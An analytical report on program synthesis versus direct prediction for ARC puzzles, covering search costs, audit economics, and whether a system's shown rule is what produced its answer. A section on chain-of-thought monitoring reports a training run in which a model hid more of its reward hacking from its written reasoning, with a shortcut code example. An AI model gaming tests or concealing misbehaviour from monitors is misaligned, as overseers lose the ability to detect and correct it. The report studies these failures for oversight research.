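Programs can still have a large advantage over direct prediction on tasks outside ARC that have short exact rules. GPT-5-Thinking's programs had such an advantage on the prime-number task of Singhal and colleagues, so the weakness at precise computation that Li and colleagues saw in 2024 persisted in a much stronger model. Case and Danger report that a version of AlexNot rediscovered known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse and noisy measurements.

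Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues applied their method to a harder practical problem, correcting errors in quantum computers. A decoder receives partial information about the errors and has to infer the correction. Their system built decoders from 38 basic operations and tested them on 200,000 cases not used in the search. One of them failed on 3.17% of cases and took 36 milliseconds per case. The most accurate published decoder in the comparison failed on about 2.8% and took 271 milliseconds. AlphaEvolve, writing unrestricted Python, produced one that failed on 1.95% and took 168 milliseconds. These results show that programs can compete with expert designs on a problem with no single obvious rule. The comparison left out neural networks, which can also do this job, so it doesn't show whether they are better or worse at it than programs. The problem suits program search because researchers can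 simulate as many cases as they like, and so can quickly rule out a decoder that only happens to fit a few examples.

Whether a rule is short depends on the vocabulary used to write it. Nguyen and Trinh generated 12,000 puzzle rules in a specialised language. One of them selects the object with the smallest extent along one diagonal, shifts it up by one cell and draws the original above the shifted copy. That takes only a few words in their language, but few people would guess it from examples. Direct predictors did badly on such puzzles too. NVARC solved 2 of 30 that it had not trained on, or 6 with test-time training. Versions of Qwen3.8-27B solved between 3 and 5 with a generous reasoning limit, although they got about 30% of the public ARC-AGI-2 inputs right. The sample is small and the grids are large, but direct predictors can evidently do badly even when the hidden rule is short.

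The same dependence on vocabulary affects the tasks where programs fall behind. The mouse-sniffing program did well with a vocabulary of ready-made distances and accelerations. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation used concepts that chess experts had decades to name, yet it was still weaker than a small network. A better short formula for chess may exist undiscovered, or the network's advantage may come from thousands of small adjustments that no formula could summarise, in which case a better search for formulas would not help.

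Li and colleagues suggest enlarging the vocabulary by writing programs in a language whose basic operations are trained networks. "More horizontal than vertical" could then be a single operation, and a program could sort shapes by it in one line. As with the chess engine, a reader could follow the program's code but not the computation inside the networks it calls.

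## What it costs to search for a program

A larger vocabulary makes more rules short, but it also gives a search more combinations to try. If a language has b building blocks and a program chains d of them together, there are about

`b^d`

possible programs. With 100 blocks there are a million programs of three steps and ten billion of five. A computer that tests a million programs a second would finish the three-step programs in one second and the five-step ones in just under three hours, but seven steps would take about three years. Doubling the vocabulary to 200 blocks makes the five-step search 32 times longer. That can still be a good trade. If the new blocks let three steps do the work of five, the search has only eight million programs to try.

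Hand-made languages have had mixed results on ARC. Li and colleagues note that the first successful systems searched for programs in such languages. One of them won the first ARC contest and solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC, although its designer had looked at those tasks while building it. In *Efficient Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), Eric Pang mentions a later attempt with 77 hand-written operations that solved only 4.5%.

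### How many programs a model has to write

A language model skips most of these combinations by proposing only programs that look plausible. The cost then depends on how often it gets one right. If each program has an independent chance p of being correct, the chance that at least one of k programs is correct is

`1 − (1 − p)^k`

| Chance that one program is correct | 384 programs | 2,048 programs | 20,000 programs |
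|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 32% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 19% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 2% | 18% |

When a correct program is ten times rarer, the model has to write about ten times as many programs to have the same chance of finding one. If tasks are spread evenly across these tenfold steps in difficulty, each tenfold increase in the search budget adds roughly the same number of solved tasks. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) reports a matching pattern, with scores typically rising with the logarithm of the search budget. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the system recognises a correct program when it has one, whereas a wrong rule that is consistent with the examples passes the same check.

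Li and colleagues' program writer solved 38% of ARC's public validation tasks with 20,000 programs per task. The full system needed too much computation for the ARC contest's computers, so they cut the number of programs to 384 according to their table of results, or 336 according to their text, and the score fell to 14%. If each program had a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving its task, the score would have dropped from nearly 100% to about 32% at 384 programs. The tasks therefore seem to have varied greatly in difficulty, since some were solved within a few hundred programs while most remained unsolved after 20,000.

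Direct prediction's score fell much less, from 43% to 32.25%, even though it lost test-time training and reranking and considered fewer candidate outputs. On the contest's hidden tasks, which were harder, programs solved 4%, direct prediction 18% and the combination 19%. At most about a fifth of the combination's correct answers on these tasks could have come with a program, compared with up to two-thirds for the full system on the public tasks. A tight budget can therefore remove most of a combined system's readable answers but still leave it with a respectable score.

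### From 8,000 programs to ten

The best-known early search was even more wasteful. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt describes having GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and choosing among them by how well they fitted the examples. Pang's rough estimate of the cost is $400 a task, which is 8,000 times the price of a single GPT-4o answer. In a discussion of the work, Greenblatt put the cost of the whole project, including development, at around $40,000.

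Pang noticed that such systems start from nothing on every puzzle, so a system that has worked out how objects fall in one puzzle has to work it out again in the next. Pang's system keeps a library of programs, which starts empty. For each new puzzle, it runs every stored program on the examples. It then shows the language model Grok-4 two programs, favouring those that came closest, along with the differences between their outputs and the correct ones. Grok-4 writes new programs, and the system adds the best one to the library. One pass through 1,000 training puzzles produced 538 programs. After that, the system needed only ten calls to Grok-4 per hidden task.

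The table compares this with Greenblatt's search, with an earlier system by Jeremy Berman that also evolved Python programs, and with Grok-4 answering directly. The last row's cost comes from a comparison that Kellogg (2025) posted.

| System | Programs or calls per task | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | about 8,000 | 43.0% | about $400 (estimate) |
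| Berman, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | up to 500 | 53.6% | about $29 (estimate) |
| Pang, with Grok-4 | 10 | 77.1% | $2.56 |
| Grok-4 alone | no programs | 66.7% | $1.01 |

Much of the fall in price must come from better models, as Pang acknowledges. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both used Grok-4. Searching for programs raised the score by ten points and cost about two and a half times as much. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, Pang's system scored 26.0% at $3.97 a task, against 16.0% for Grok-4 alone. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a total of $476 for that test, which is $3.97 for each of 120 tasks. The price therefore seems to leave out the thousand calls that built the library. At a similar price per call, those would have added a few hundred dollars.

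Pourcel and colleagues tried to raise p instead. Their system, SOAR, makes 6,000 attempts per task, half of them new programs and half repairs to promising ones that failed. It then trains the model on its own attempts. Every failed program can become a training example, because it correctly solves a different puzzle, the one with the outputs it produced.

A small model with seven billion parameters solved 1% of the ARC-AGI-1 public test tasks with one attempt per task, and 5.63% with 6,000 fresh attempts. Using half the attempts for repairs raised this to 14.25%, and repeated training raised it to 36.25%. One round of training took about 5% of the computation. Without training, the model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts, so more attempts would have achieved little. SOAR's best score, 52%, came from pooling the attempts of five models, a total of 30,000 per task.

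Searching for a program in 2026 is expensive only compared with direct prediction. Imbue (2026) used an evolutionary search to raise the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 from 12.1% to 34.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for $2.67 a task, and reached 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro for $8.71. The start-up Confluence Labs reports 97.9% on the public tasks for $11.77, using programs that language models write. The agents that Frieder describes reached their 87.22 with only four graphics processors.

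### AlexNot

Case and Danger took the opposite route with AlexNot, which has no neural network to train or run. It evolves a population of programs and uses explicit pattern-matchers, based on ideas such as movement and counting, to guide the search towards promising ones. If the pattern-matchers reduced the plausible blocks at each step from 100 to ten, a five-step search would shrink from ten billion programs to 100,000.

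AlexNot takes 30 seconds of processor time per task, which costs $0.000035. On the contest's hardware it finishes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes, leaving almost the whole time limit for NVARC, the neural system that Case and Danger combined it with. They call AlexNot more than 5,000 times cheaper than the best contest entries of 2025. That comparison slightly favors AlexNot, because ARC Prize lists the same cost for all the winning entries, $0.20 a task, which may reflect the hardware the contest allowed more than what each entry needed.

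AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which is low by the standards of 2026, but the test's designers had removed every puzzle that brute force could solve. AlexNot shows that a search can be cheap without a neural network if its designers supply good hints, although the price per task doesn't include the work of finding those hints.

Case and Danger argue that explicit reasoning is good for safety both because people can read it and because of how little computing power it needs. They think it can help AI build robust models of cause and effect that people can read and verify. Because it runs on ordinary computers, many people could use and check it, which would also work against the concentration of power in a few companies. They do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and present AlexNot as a demonstration of what neural systems are missing.

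The argument is strongest for the tasks that AlexNot can solve. NVARC produces no explicit rule, and if AlexNot did as well on the hidden tasks as on the public ones, NVARC supplied at least 58% of the correct answers behind their joint score of 31.53%. AlexNot, which is open and uses little compute, would then have supplied at most 42%.

### Paying once or paying for every answer

Scores per dollar on ARC understate the value of a program, because each puzzle needs an answer for only one or two new inputs and the program is then of no further use. Google's scheduling function, by contrast, has run constantly for years since AlphaEvolve found it. A direct predictor has to process every new input with a neural network, while a short program costs almost nothing to run again. Ignoring that tiny cost, a program pays for itself after

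`(cost of search + cost of audit) / cost per prediction`

inputs. With Pang's $2.56 for the search, $1.01 for a direct answer from Grok-4 and no audit, the program is cheaper from the third input onwards.

If a reviewer takes an hour to read and test the program, at a cost of $100, the program pays for itself only at the 102nd input, and the review accounts for more than 97% of the total cost. Reducing the cost of a search as cheap as Pang's would therefore hardly matter to anyone who intends to audit the program.

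The direct predictor may also need checking. If a person spends $5 worth of time checking each of its answers, the audited program is cheaper from the 18th input. The reviewer approves a program once, but approving one prediction gives little reason to trust the next. Skalse had this saving in mind when arguing that automation is worth little if someone has to check every output.

Direct prediction can also be far cheaper than a call to Grok-4. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that learned from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The 67 cents comes to less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 public tasks. If nobody checked the network's answers, the audited program would need about 61,000 inputs to break even with it. Cost alone would then rarely justify the program, so the reason to use it would have to be safety or accuracy. The network's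 44% is well below Pang's 77.1%.

For safety, the extra cost is worth paying when it is smaller than the harm it prevents. In the emergency department that sorts patients by urgency, if search and audit cost $103 and the program sorts 1,000 lists, the cost is about ten cents a list. If reading the program removes a 1 in 10,000 chance per list of putting the wrong patient first, the expense is worth it when such a mistake does more than about $1,000 of harm, which it easily could. For a program that runs only once, the threshold would be about $1 million. Explicit rules are therefore most attractive for decisions that recur in the same form and can do serious harm, and least attractive for one-off questions.

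These figures assume that the search succeeds and that the reviewer finds the fault. A failed search costs as much as a successful one, and someone still has to answer the question. If a company's product often left customers to do that themselves, the company would probably lose them.

### What competition rewards

Competition favours explicit rules when they improve performance. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program to score higher on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, without needing a safety requirement to do so. ARC Prize lists a similar system by Rodionov at 99.0% for a total of $400, while a system that learned by adjusting a network's weights scored 63.1% for $4,788. Different teams built these systems using different models, so the prices are weak evidence about the methods in general, but they do show that writing a game's rules as a program isn't always more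 expensive.

The same pressure has produced written models inside a commercial product. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes ARC Prize's finding that Astra builds "the most precise symbolic model of novel environments we've seen". Marcus, who has long argued for such models, adds that no outsider knows how robust the ability is or much about how the system works. One of Astra's notes, which evidently helped it win, begins `L8: hub q2 (8↓)`, and a person would need a key to read it.

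A company that competes on scores has a reason to write rules and run them, but much less reason to pay a reviewer. Saving computing time sometimes happens to make programs more readable too. Pourcel and colleagues made SOAR favour shorter programs when choosing training examples, because long ones slowed it down, and shorter programs are usually easier to read. However, brevity did not help readers understand Astra's shorthand.

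Where direct prediction is cheaper or solves more tasks, competition discourages companies from using explicit rules. A company that insists on them has to charge more or handle fewer tasks, and its customers may never notice the errors it avoids. The company also pays for the audit, although patients or defendants would suffer most of the harm from a fault. Rudin's proposal to forbid black boxes where an equally accurate interpretable model exists would help because it would apply to every competitor, but it would not cover tasks on which the readable program is less accurate.

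Case and Danger prefer methods that companies would adopt out of self-interest. They propose ways for language models to turn themselves into partly symbolic systems, and they call these methods "business-incentive-gradient-compatible". So far these are only design sketches, but the results on ARC-AGI-3 give them some support. ARC Prize expects falling costs to allow more tasks to be automated in general. Cheaper search would make it affordable to find more programs, but an hour of a reviewer's time would cost as much as before.

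## Whether the rule shown is the rule that produced the answer

A reviewer wastes time checking a rule if it had nothing to do with the answer. A system can show people a program, a rule in words or an account of its reasoning. In the list puzzle, with the input [2,3,1], these might look as follows.

| What the system shows | How it gets to [3,2,1] |
|---|---|
| The program `sorted(x, reverse=True)` | A computer runs the program |
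| The rule "put the numbers in order, largest first" | A network reads the rule and writes an answer |
| The reasoning "both outputs fall from left to right, so this one should too" | A network writes the reasoning and then an answer |

Only the executed program is guaranteed to show the rule that produced the answer. If someone deletes `reverse=True`, the output becomes [1,2,3], and anyone who knows Python can predict this. Changing a rule stated in words would probably change the answer too, but nothing guarantees that the network follows the rule. It may have reached the answer through its written reasoning or in some other way. The program's guarantee covers only the steps written in its code, not the output of any network it calls, as the chess engine does to score a position.

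### Spirals and spurious cues

Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, use visual puzzles from 1970 to argue for expressing rules as programs that can be run. Each Bongard problem has six drawings that share a feature and six that don't, and the solver has to state the difference. A model's stated rule may be that one group contains spirals, while its labels actually depend on another cue. If every spiral happened to contain more ink than the other drawings, for example, a model that measured ink would label every drawing correctly, and its stated rule would look convincing. Langenfeld and colleagues argue that an executable program provides "a verifiable link between reasoning and outcome", and that its intermediate steps make mistakes easier to diagnose. They did not measure how often a model's stated rule differs from the one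 it uses.

In their system, a model that handles images and text proposes rules in English and writes programs to test them. To separate elongated shapes from compact ones, a program can calculate how round each shape is, but it needs a cut-off for "compact". The model suggests a range, and an automatic search tries 15 values in it. The system keeps the programs with the best score, provided they label at least 90% of the example drawings correctly. It then labels new drawings by majority vote among those programs. If no program reaches 90%, the model labels the new drawings itself.

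With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system solved 51 problems, compared with 44 for Claude alone and 47 for the average person. In a separate test, the researchers supplied the correct rule and asked for labels on drawings they had held back. Programs alone got 82.1% right, Claude's own reasoning 83.5%, and the combination 86.5%. Requiring a program would therefore have reduced accuracy only slightly in this test.

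The label may still not come from the stated rule. The computer runs only the Python, not the English, so a program written for the rule "spirals" could actually measure ink. The label would then follow the program but not the stated rule, although someone reading the code could notice the mismatch. When several programs vote, the majority may outvote a program that someone has read and approved. When the model labels the drawings itself, no program connects the stated rule to the label.

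### From Python to English

In September 2025 Jeremy Berman gave up executable rules, keeping the evolutionary method of the 2024 system but replacing its Python functions with English. Evolving Python functions had raised the language model's score on ARC-AGI-1 from 14% to 53.6%, according to ARC Prize. Berman explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that functions had the advantage of being "deterministic and testable". But the transformations in ARC-AGI-2 were often so complex that Python code for them would have been unwieldy and brittle.

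The model Grok-4 first writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. Other copies of Grok-4 apply each set to the example inputs, and the system scores the results, giving partial credit for correct cells. If no set works perfectly, Grok-4 revises the best five based on the errors in their outputs. If that fails too, it writes five more sets that combine the strongest ones.

The system scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a record at the time, at a total cost of $3,648 according to ARC Prize. Pang's library of Python programs, which also used Grok-4, had scored 26.0% for $476. The English-based system scored 3.4 points higher, or about four more tasks in 120, at nearly eight times the cost. The two systems differed in other ways, so the gain may not come from the switch from Python to English.

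English instructions are harder to test than Python functions. If a Python function fails on an example, the function is wrong, but if English instructions fail, the mistake may be in the instructions or in how a copy of Grok-4 applied them. Badly written instructions can also pass, because a capable model can infer what they were supposed to mean. The score therefore measures the instructions and the model together, and it may change if the system runs the same test again.

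Berman gives a good reason to worry that a model will misapply a correct instruction. In a collection of more than 100,000 reasoning records, models wrote obviously false instructions. They could spend 20 minutes on a puzzle, confidently describe an object as symmetrical when it plainly wasn't, and still miss the error after a correction. A model that misjudges symmetry in this way could receive the correct instruction "turn every symmetrical shape blue" and colour the wrong shapes, and someone who checked only the instruction would not find the mistake.

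People who can't program can read a rule written in English and apply it by hand. If their grid differs from the system's, either the instruction was vague or the person or the system failed to follow it. Claas Beger and colleagues found that stated rules matched outputs in over 90% of the cases they examined, but a match is limited evidence that the model used the rule, because it can reach the same output by another route. A better test is to edit the instruction, for example by changing "blue" to "red". If the shapes stay blue, the model is not following the instruction. If they turn red, the model has followed that word on that input, but the reviewer still doesn't know how it decides which shapes are symmetrical.

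Berman's reason for abandoning Python has become weaker as models have improved, since the programs in Confluence Labs' system solved nearly all the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. In OPINE-World, a 2026 entry on ARC Prize's list for the ARC-AGI-3 games, one agent plays the game while another rewrites a program that simulates it and tries to break that program. But in the experiment by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, Gemini still solved many fewer tasks when it had to write a program, so Berman may have been partly right.

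### A penalty on written reasoning

Most leading models now reason in writing before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this monitoring could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs, but that researchers worry it may be fragile. A training accident at Google shows one way it can fail.

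The accident concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Dragan and Popa explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

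Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words about reward hacking | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

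The model was probably cheating more, but anyone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that it was behaving much better. If hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run in which the thoughts were no longer visible, talk of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty on the thoughts caused the fall in such talk.

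This is one small run, and even at its end the reasoning mentioned almost two-thirds of the hacks, so reading it was still worthwhile. But the amount of suspicious text no longer indicated the amount of cheating, and nobody could have discovered this from the text alone. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The same penalty would affect an executed program differently. Suppose the correct rule for the list puzzle is sorting, and a model submits

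```
if x == [2,3,1]: return [3,2,1]
return x[::-1]
```

The first line is a shortcut that gets one known test right. If training penalises lines like this, the model can remove the line, but then the program fails the test. Or it can disguise the line, perhaps by checking whether the first number is 2 and the total is 6. Training can therefore make the program harder to read, but any shortcut that affects the output must still be somewhere in the code, because the computer does only what the code tells it to do. Comments in the code can be as misleading as a chain of thought, because the computer ignores them.

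The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses incidents at Anthropic similar to Google's accident, and warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional. If developers use reasoning from a model that misleads in this way to start training its successor, the successor could partly inherit the habit. The post also notes that Anthropic relied little on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report, which limits the damage to those claims.

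Even without accidents, chains of thought may become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could cause this. The first is reasoning without writing anything down, which improves as base models get better at predicting text and with some changes in architecture. A model that can solve a problem this way doesn't have to write out the steps that matter. The second is controlling what the chain of thought contains, which can improve with reinforcement learning and with training on model-generated text. Both are imperfect measures, but OpenAI concludes from them that reading the chain of thought will become less reliable as models grow more capable.

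Developers may also be slow to notice how much control a model has over its chain of thought. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

### One rule for ten inputs

When a system shows no rule, people can still check whether it behaves as if it had one. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConceptARC at Scale* with 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts in ConceptARC, the collection that Li and colleagues used to compare programs with direct prediction. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test inputs, several times more than usual. A program generates all of them, so one rule accounts for every correct output. The researchers reviewed every puzzle by hand to confirm that the examples determine the rule, and corrected the 6.2% that had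 faults.

Qwen3.5-27B, the best open-weight model tested, gave the right grid for 63.48% of the test inputs. It solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23.17%, whereas a correct program would always solve all ten.

Two simple calculations help to interpret the 23%. If the model had either fully grasped or completely missed each rule, it would have solved all ten inputs on about 63% of the puzzles. If its errors had fallen at random across all inputs, it would have managed this on only

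`0.6348¹⁰ ≈ 1%`

of them. The real figure lies in between, so the model's success depends on the puzzle but varies a good deal within each one.

A score of seven out of ten could mean that the model had the right rule and applied it carelessly, or that it consistently applied a wrong rule that agrees with the right one on seven inputs. Programs can fail in the second way too, as `x[::-1]` does in the list puzzle if the intended rule is sorting. But a reviewer could read the program's code and find the one fault behind all three failures. Mondorf and colleagues did not ask the models to state rules, so a reader can't tell from the scores whether a model was careless or had the wrong rule.

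However, a model can be consistent without writing down a rule. The researchers also trained a small network called VARC from scratch on the examples. It solved all ten inputs on 2% of the puzzles when trained on three examples per puzzle, and on 58.3% when trained on 24, a higher share than any of the much larger language models achieved. The extra examples apparently helped VARC learn the rules better, but a person would still have to infer from its outputs what it had learned.

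Mondorf and colleagues also looked for traces of rules inside the models. They recorded a model's internal activity just after it read the third example, and averaged the recordings over eight sets of examples for each puzzle. They then measured how often two puzzles that shared a property had more similar activity than two that didn't. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time. The table shows the results for the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where the strongest pattern peaked.

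| Property that the puzzles share | How often their activity was more similar |
|---|---|
| Operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving | 73.4% |
| Concept, such as "inside and outside" | 64.5% |
| Layout of the grid | 62.5% |
| Way of selecting which objects to change | 57.7% |

The activity clustered mainly by operation, even when the puzzles followed very different rules. The figure for operations fell only to 71.6% when the researchers compared visually similar puzzles, so the grids' appearance does not fully explain the clustering. The models therefore seem to represent an operation such as recolouring in a general way that carries over between puzzles. But a rule also has to specify which objects to recolour, and the activity was least informative about that on this measure.

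The clusters show only a correlation, so it is also unclear whether the models use them to produce their answers. Mondorf and colleagues suggest testing this by shifting a model's activity towards another cluster and checking whether the model then performs that cluster's operation. Until someone runs this test, the clusters have the same weakness as a rule stated in words, because either could accompany the answer without producing it.

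### Why this program and not another

Running a program shows how it computed an answer, but not why its author chose it over the many others that fit the examples. One Bongard problem contrasts triangles with quadrilaterals. In experiments by Langenfeld and colleagues, Claude described the triangle side with the rule that the shape is triangular, while GPT-4o proposed that it is not a quadrilateral. Human raters accepted both rules. Programs that faithfully implemented these rules would both label all twelve drawings correctly, but they would classify a circle differently. Running the program for Claude's rule would show that it tests for triangles, but not why Claude chose that test.

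People can predict what a program will do without knowing why the network wrote it. The program `x[::-1]` reverses every list, whether the network wrote it because it was short, because it resembled something in the training data, or to cause harm. The reasons matter more to people who expect further programs from the same network. If the network tends to resolve ambiguities in a way they would reject, each program shows them only one result of that tendency.

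Some systems make part of the choice explicit. AlexNot's preference for programs that compress the data is written in its code, where anyone can read it. A language model's preferences are in its weights, and if people ask it to explain a choice, they get another written account that may not match how it made the choice.

Reviewers can avoid relying on that account if the system keeps every program that fits the examples, not just the one it selects. They can run all the programs on new inputs and look for disagreements, like the one over [2,3,1] in the list puzzle. Each disagreement marks a case that the examples left open. This won't identify the right program if none of them is right, as happened on about a quarter of the tasks that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues gave Gemini.

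## Whether people find the faults in a rule by checking it

Program search already checks every rule against the examples, but this check misses some faults. In the 2024 ARC experiments by Li and colleagues, about 9% of the programs that passed the check still gave the wrong answer for the new input.

A vote among the programs would remove about half of these errors. The system takes every program that fits the examples, runs it on the new input and returns the most common output. Suppose 40 programs fit a puzzle's examples and 30 of them produce the correct grid. A system that picks one at random will be wrong a quarter of the time, but the vote will be right. If 30 of the 40 make the same mistake instead, a random pick will probably be wrong and the vote will certainly be wrong. Li and colleagues found that the correct answer had a majority in about half of the puzzles where at least one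 program was wrong.

A vote among programs doesn't require a person to read them, but it fails when most of them share a fault, which can easily happen when one network wrote them all. Someone then has to examine the rule itself.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 ConceptARC tasks to three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) and asked for an output grid and a rule in English. They judged these rules by hand, along with rules that people had written in an earlier study.

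The researchers classified a rule as intended if it captured the idea behind the puzzle, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit the examples. One researcher classified each rule and another reviewed the decision. To see how much this depended on personal judgement, four of them independently classified 192 of the rules, and pairs of them agreed on 84.8% of these on average. The table gives the results for puzzles in text form, with the models free to run Python.

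| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended rule | Correct grids with an incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

The model o3 scored slightly higher than people, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

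In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and delete the first two. These numbers are arbitrary labels used in the text version of the puzzle. The rule fitted all the examples but produced the wrong grid, so this fault also showed up in the score.

Claude's rule for another puzzle had a similar fault, which the score did not reflect. The puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row, with colours coded as numbers. Claude's rule took the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-smallest number. For a row coded 3, 5, 8, this correctly gives 5. For 5, 3, 8, it still gives 5, but the middle colour is 3. Claude got the point because its rule happened to give the right answer on the test input. As with reversing and sorting a list, the examples fit both a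 rule based on position and one based on size.

More tests of the same kind don't always reveal the fault. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude used the rule that the bottom shape is the one whose colour fills the smallest share of the rectangle around it. The rule works on the examples and on every test input the designers wrote. A reader can see that it has nothing to do with which shape is underneath, and would expect it to fail on a slightly different stack.

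The percentages for people and models are only roughly comparable, because people saw coloured pictures and so had no colour numbers to exploit. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were faulty, the human figure would rise to 26%, almost level with o3's. That assumption is extreme, but the missing and unclear rules leave the size of the gap uncertain. Beger and colleagues did not test newer models.

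Reading the rules also revealed abilities that the scores did not show. When the puzzles were pictures, o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of them but the correct grid for only 29.2%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object. A developer who saw only the scores might try to improve the model's reasoning, when the larger problem was its vision.

The researchers could compare each rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended, which most reviewers can't do. A reviewer who doesn't know the right rule has to notice that something is odd. Approving a rule in English may also be of little use for the next answer, because the rule can change between runs, unlike a saved program. When Beger and colleagues ran a subset of 48 test cases three times, each model's rules received the same classification every time in only 54–56% of them.

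### The asthma rule

The best-known case of a reader catching a dangerous rule comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the weights. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One of them was

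`HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)`

which means that patients with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia.

In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that nobody needed medical training to question this rule, and that the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Because asthma makes pneumonia so dangerous, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' death rate.

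Testing the models on more of the same records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. Learning the rule would therefore have improved a model's score.

The team concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might be wrong. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive unusually aggressive treatment, in which case a network could learn that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

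The team inferred, very plausibly, that the networks had learned the asthma rule. A tester could have checked this by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in some patients' records and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. But each record had 46 facts about the patient, many of which could matter in combination, and the tester would have had to think of trying asthma. The team knew to look at asthma because they had seen it in a readable rule.

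In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a newer kind of readable model. It has a graph showing how each fact about a patient affects the predicted risk, plus ten charts for pairs of facts, and it sums the values from all of them. On records of 14,199 patients, its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Making the model readable therefore did not reduce accuracy in this comparison, although no neural network was included. The model learned the asthma pattern again. In its graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected that early or aggressive treatment explained these patterns as well.

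### Watching the wrong paddle

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a comparable fault in agents that play Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Their agents take a list of the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose a move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions.

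When the researchers traced one of the tree's decisions in a game, they saw that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. The opponent in Pong follows the ball with a short delay, so the height of its paddle is over 99% correlated with the height of the ball. An agent can therefore play well by copying the opponent.

To confirm this, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary deep-learning agents, which had no tree to read. The researchers had checked those agents with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a decision. The maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. They showed that the ball mattered in some way, but not that the agents depended on the opponent.

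The readable agents were easy to repair. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

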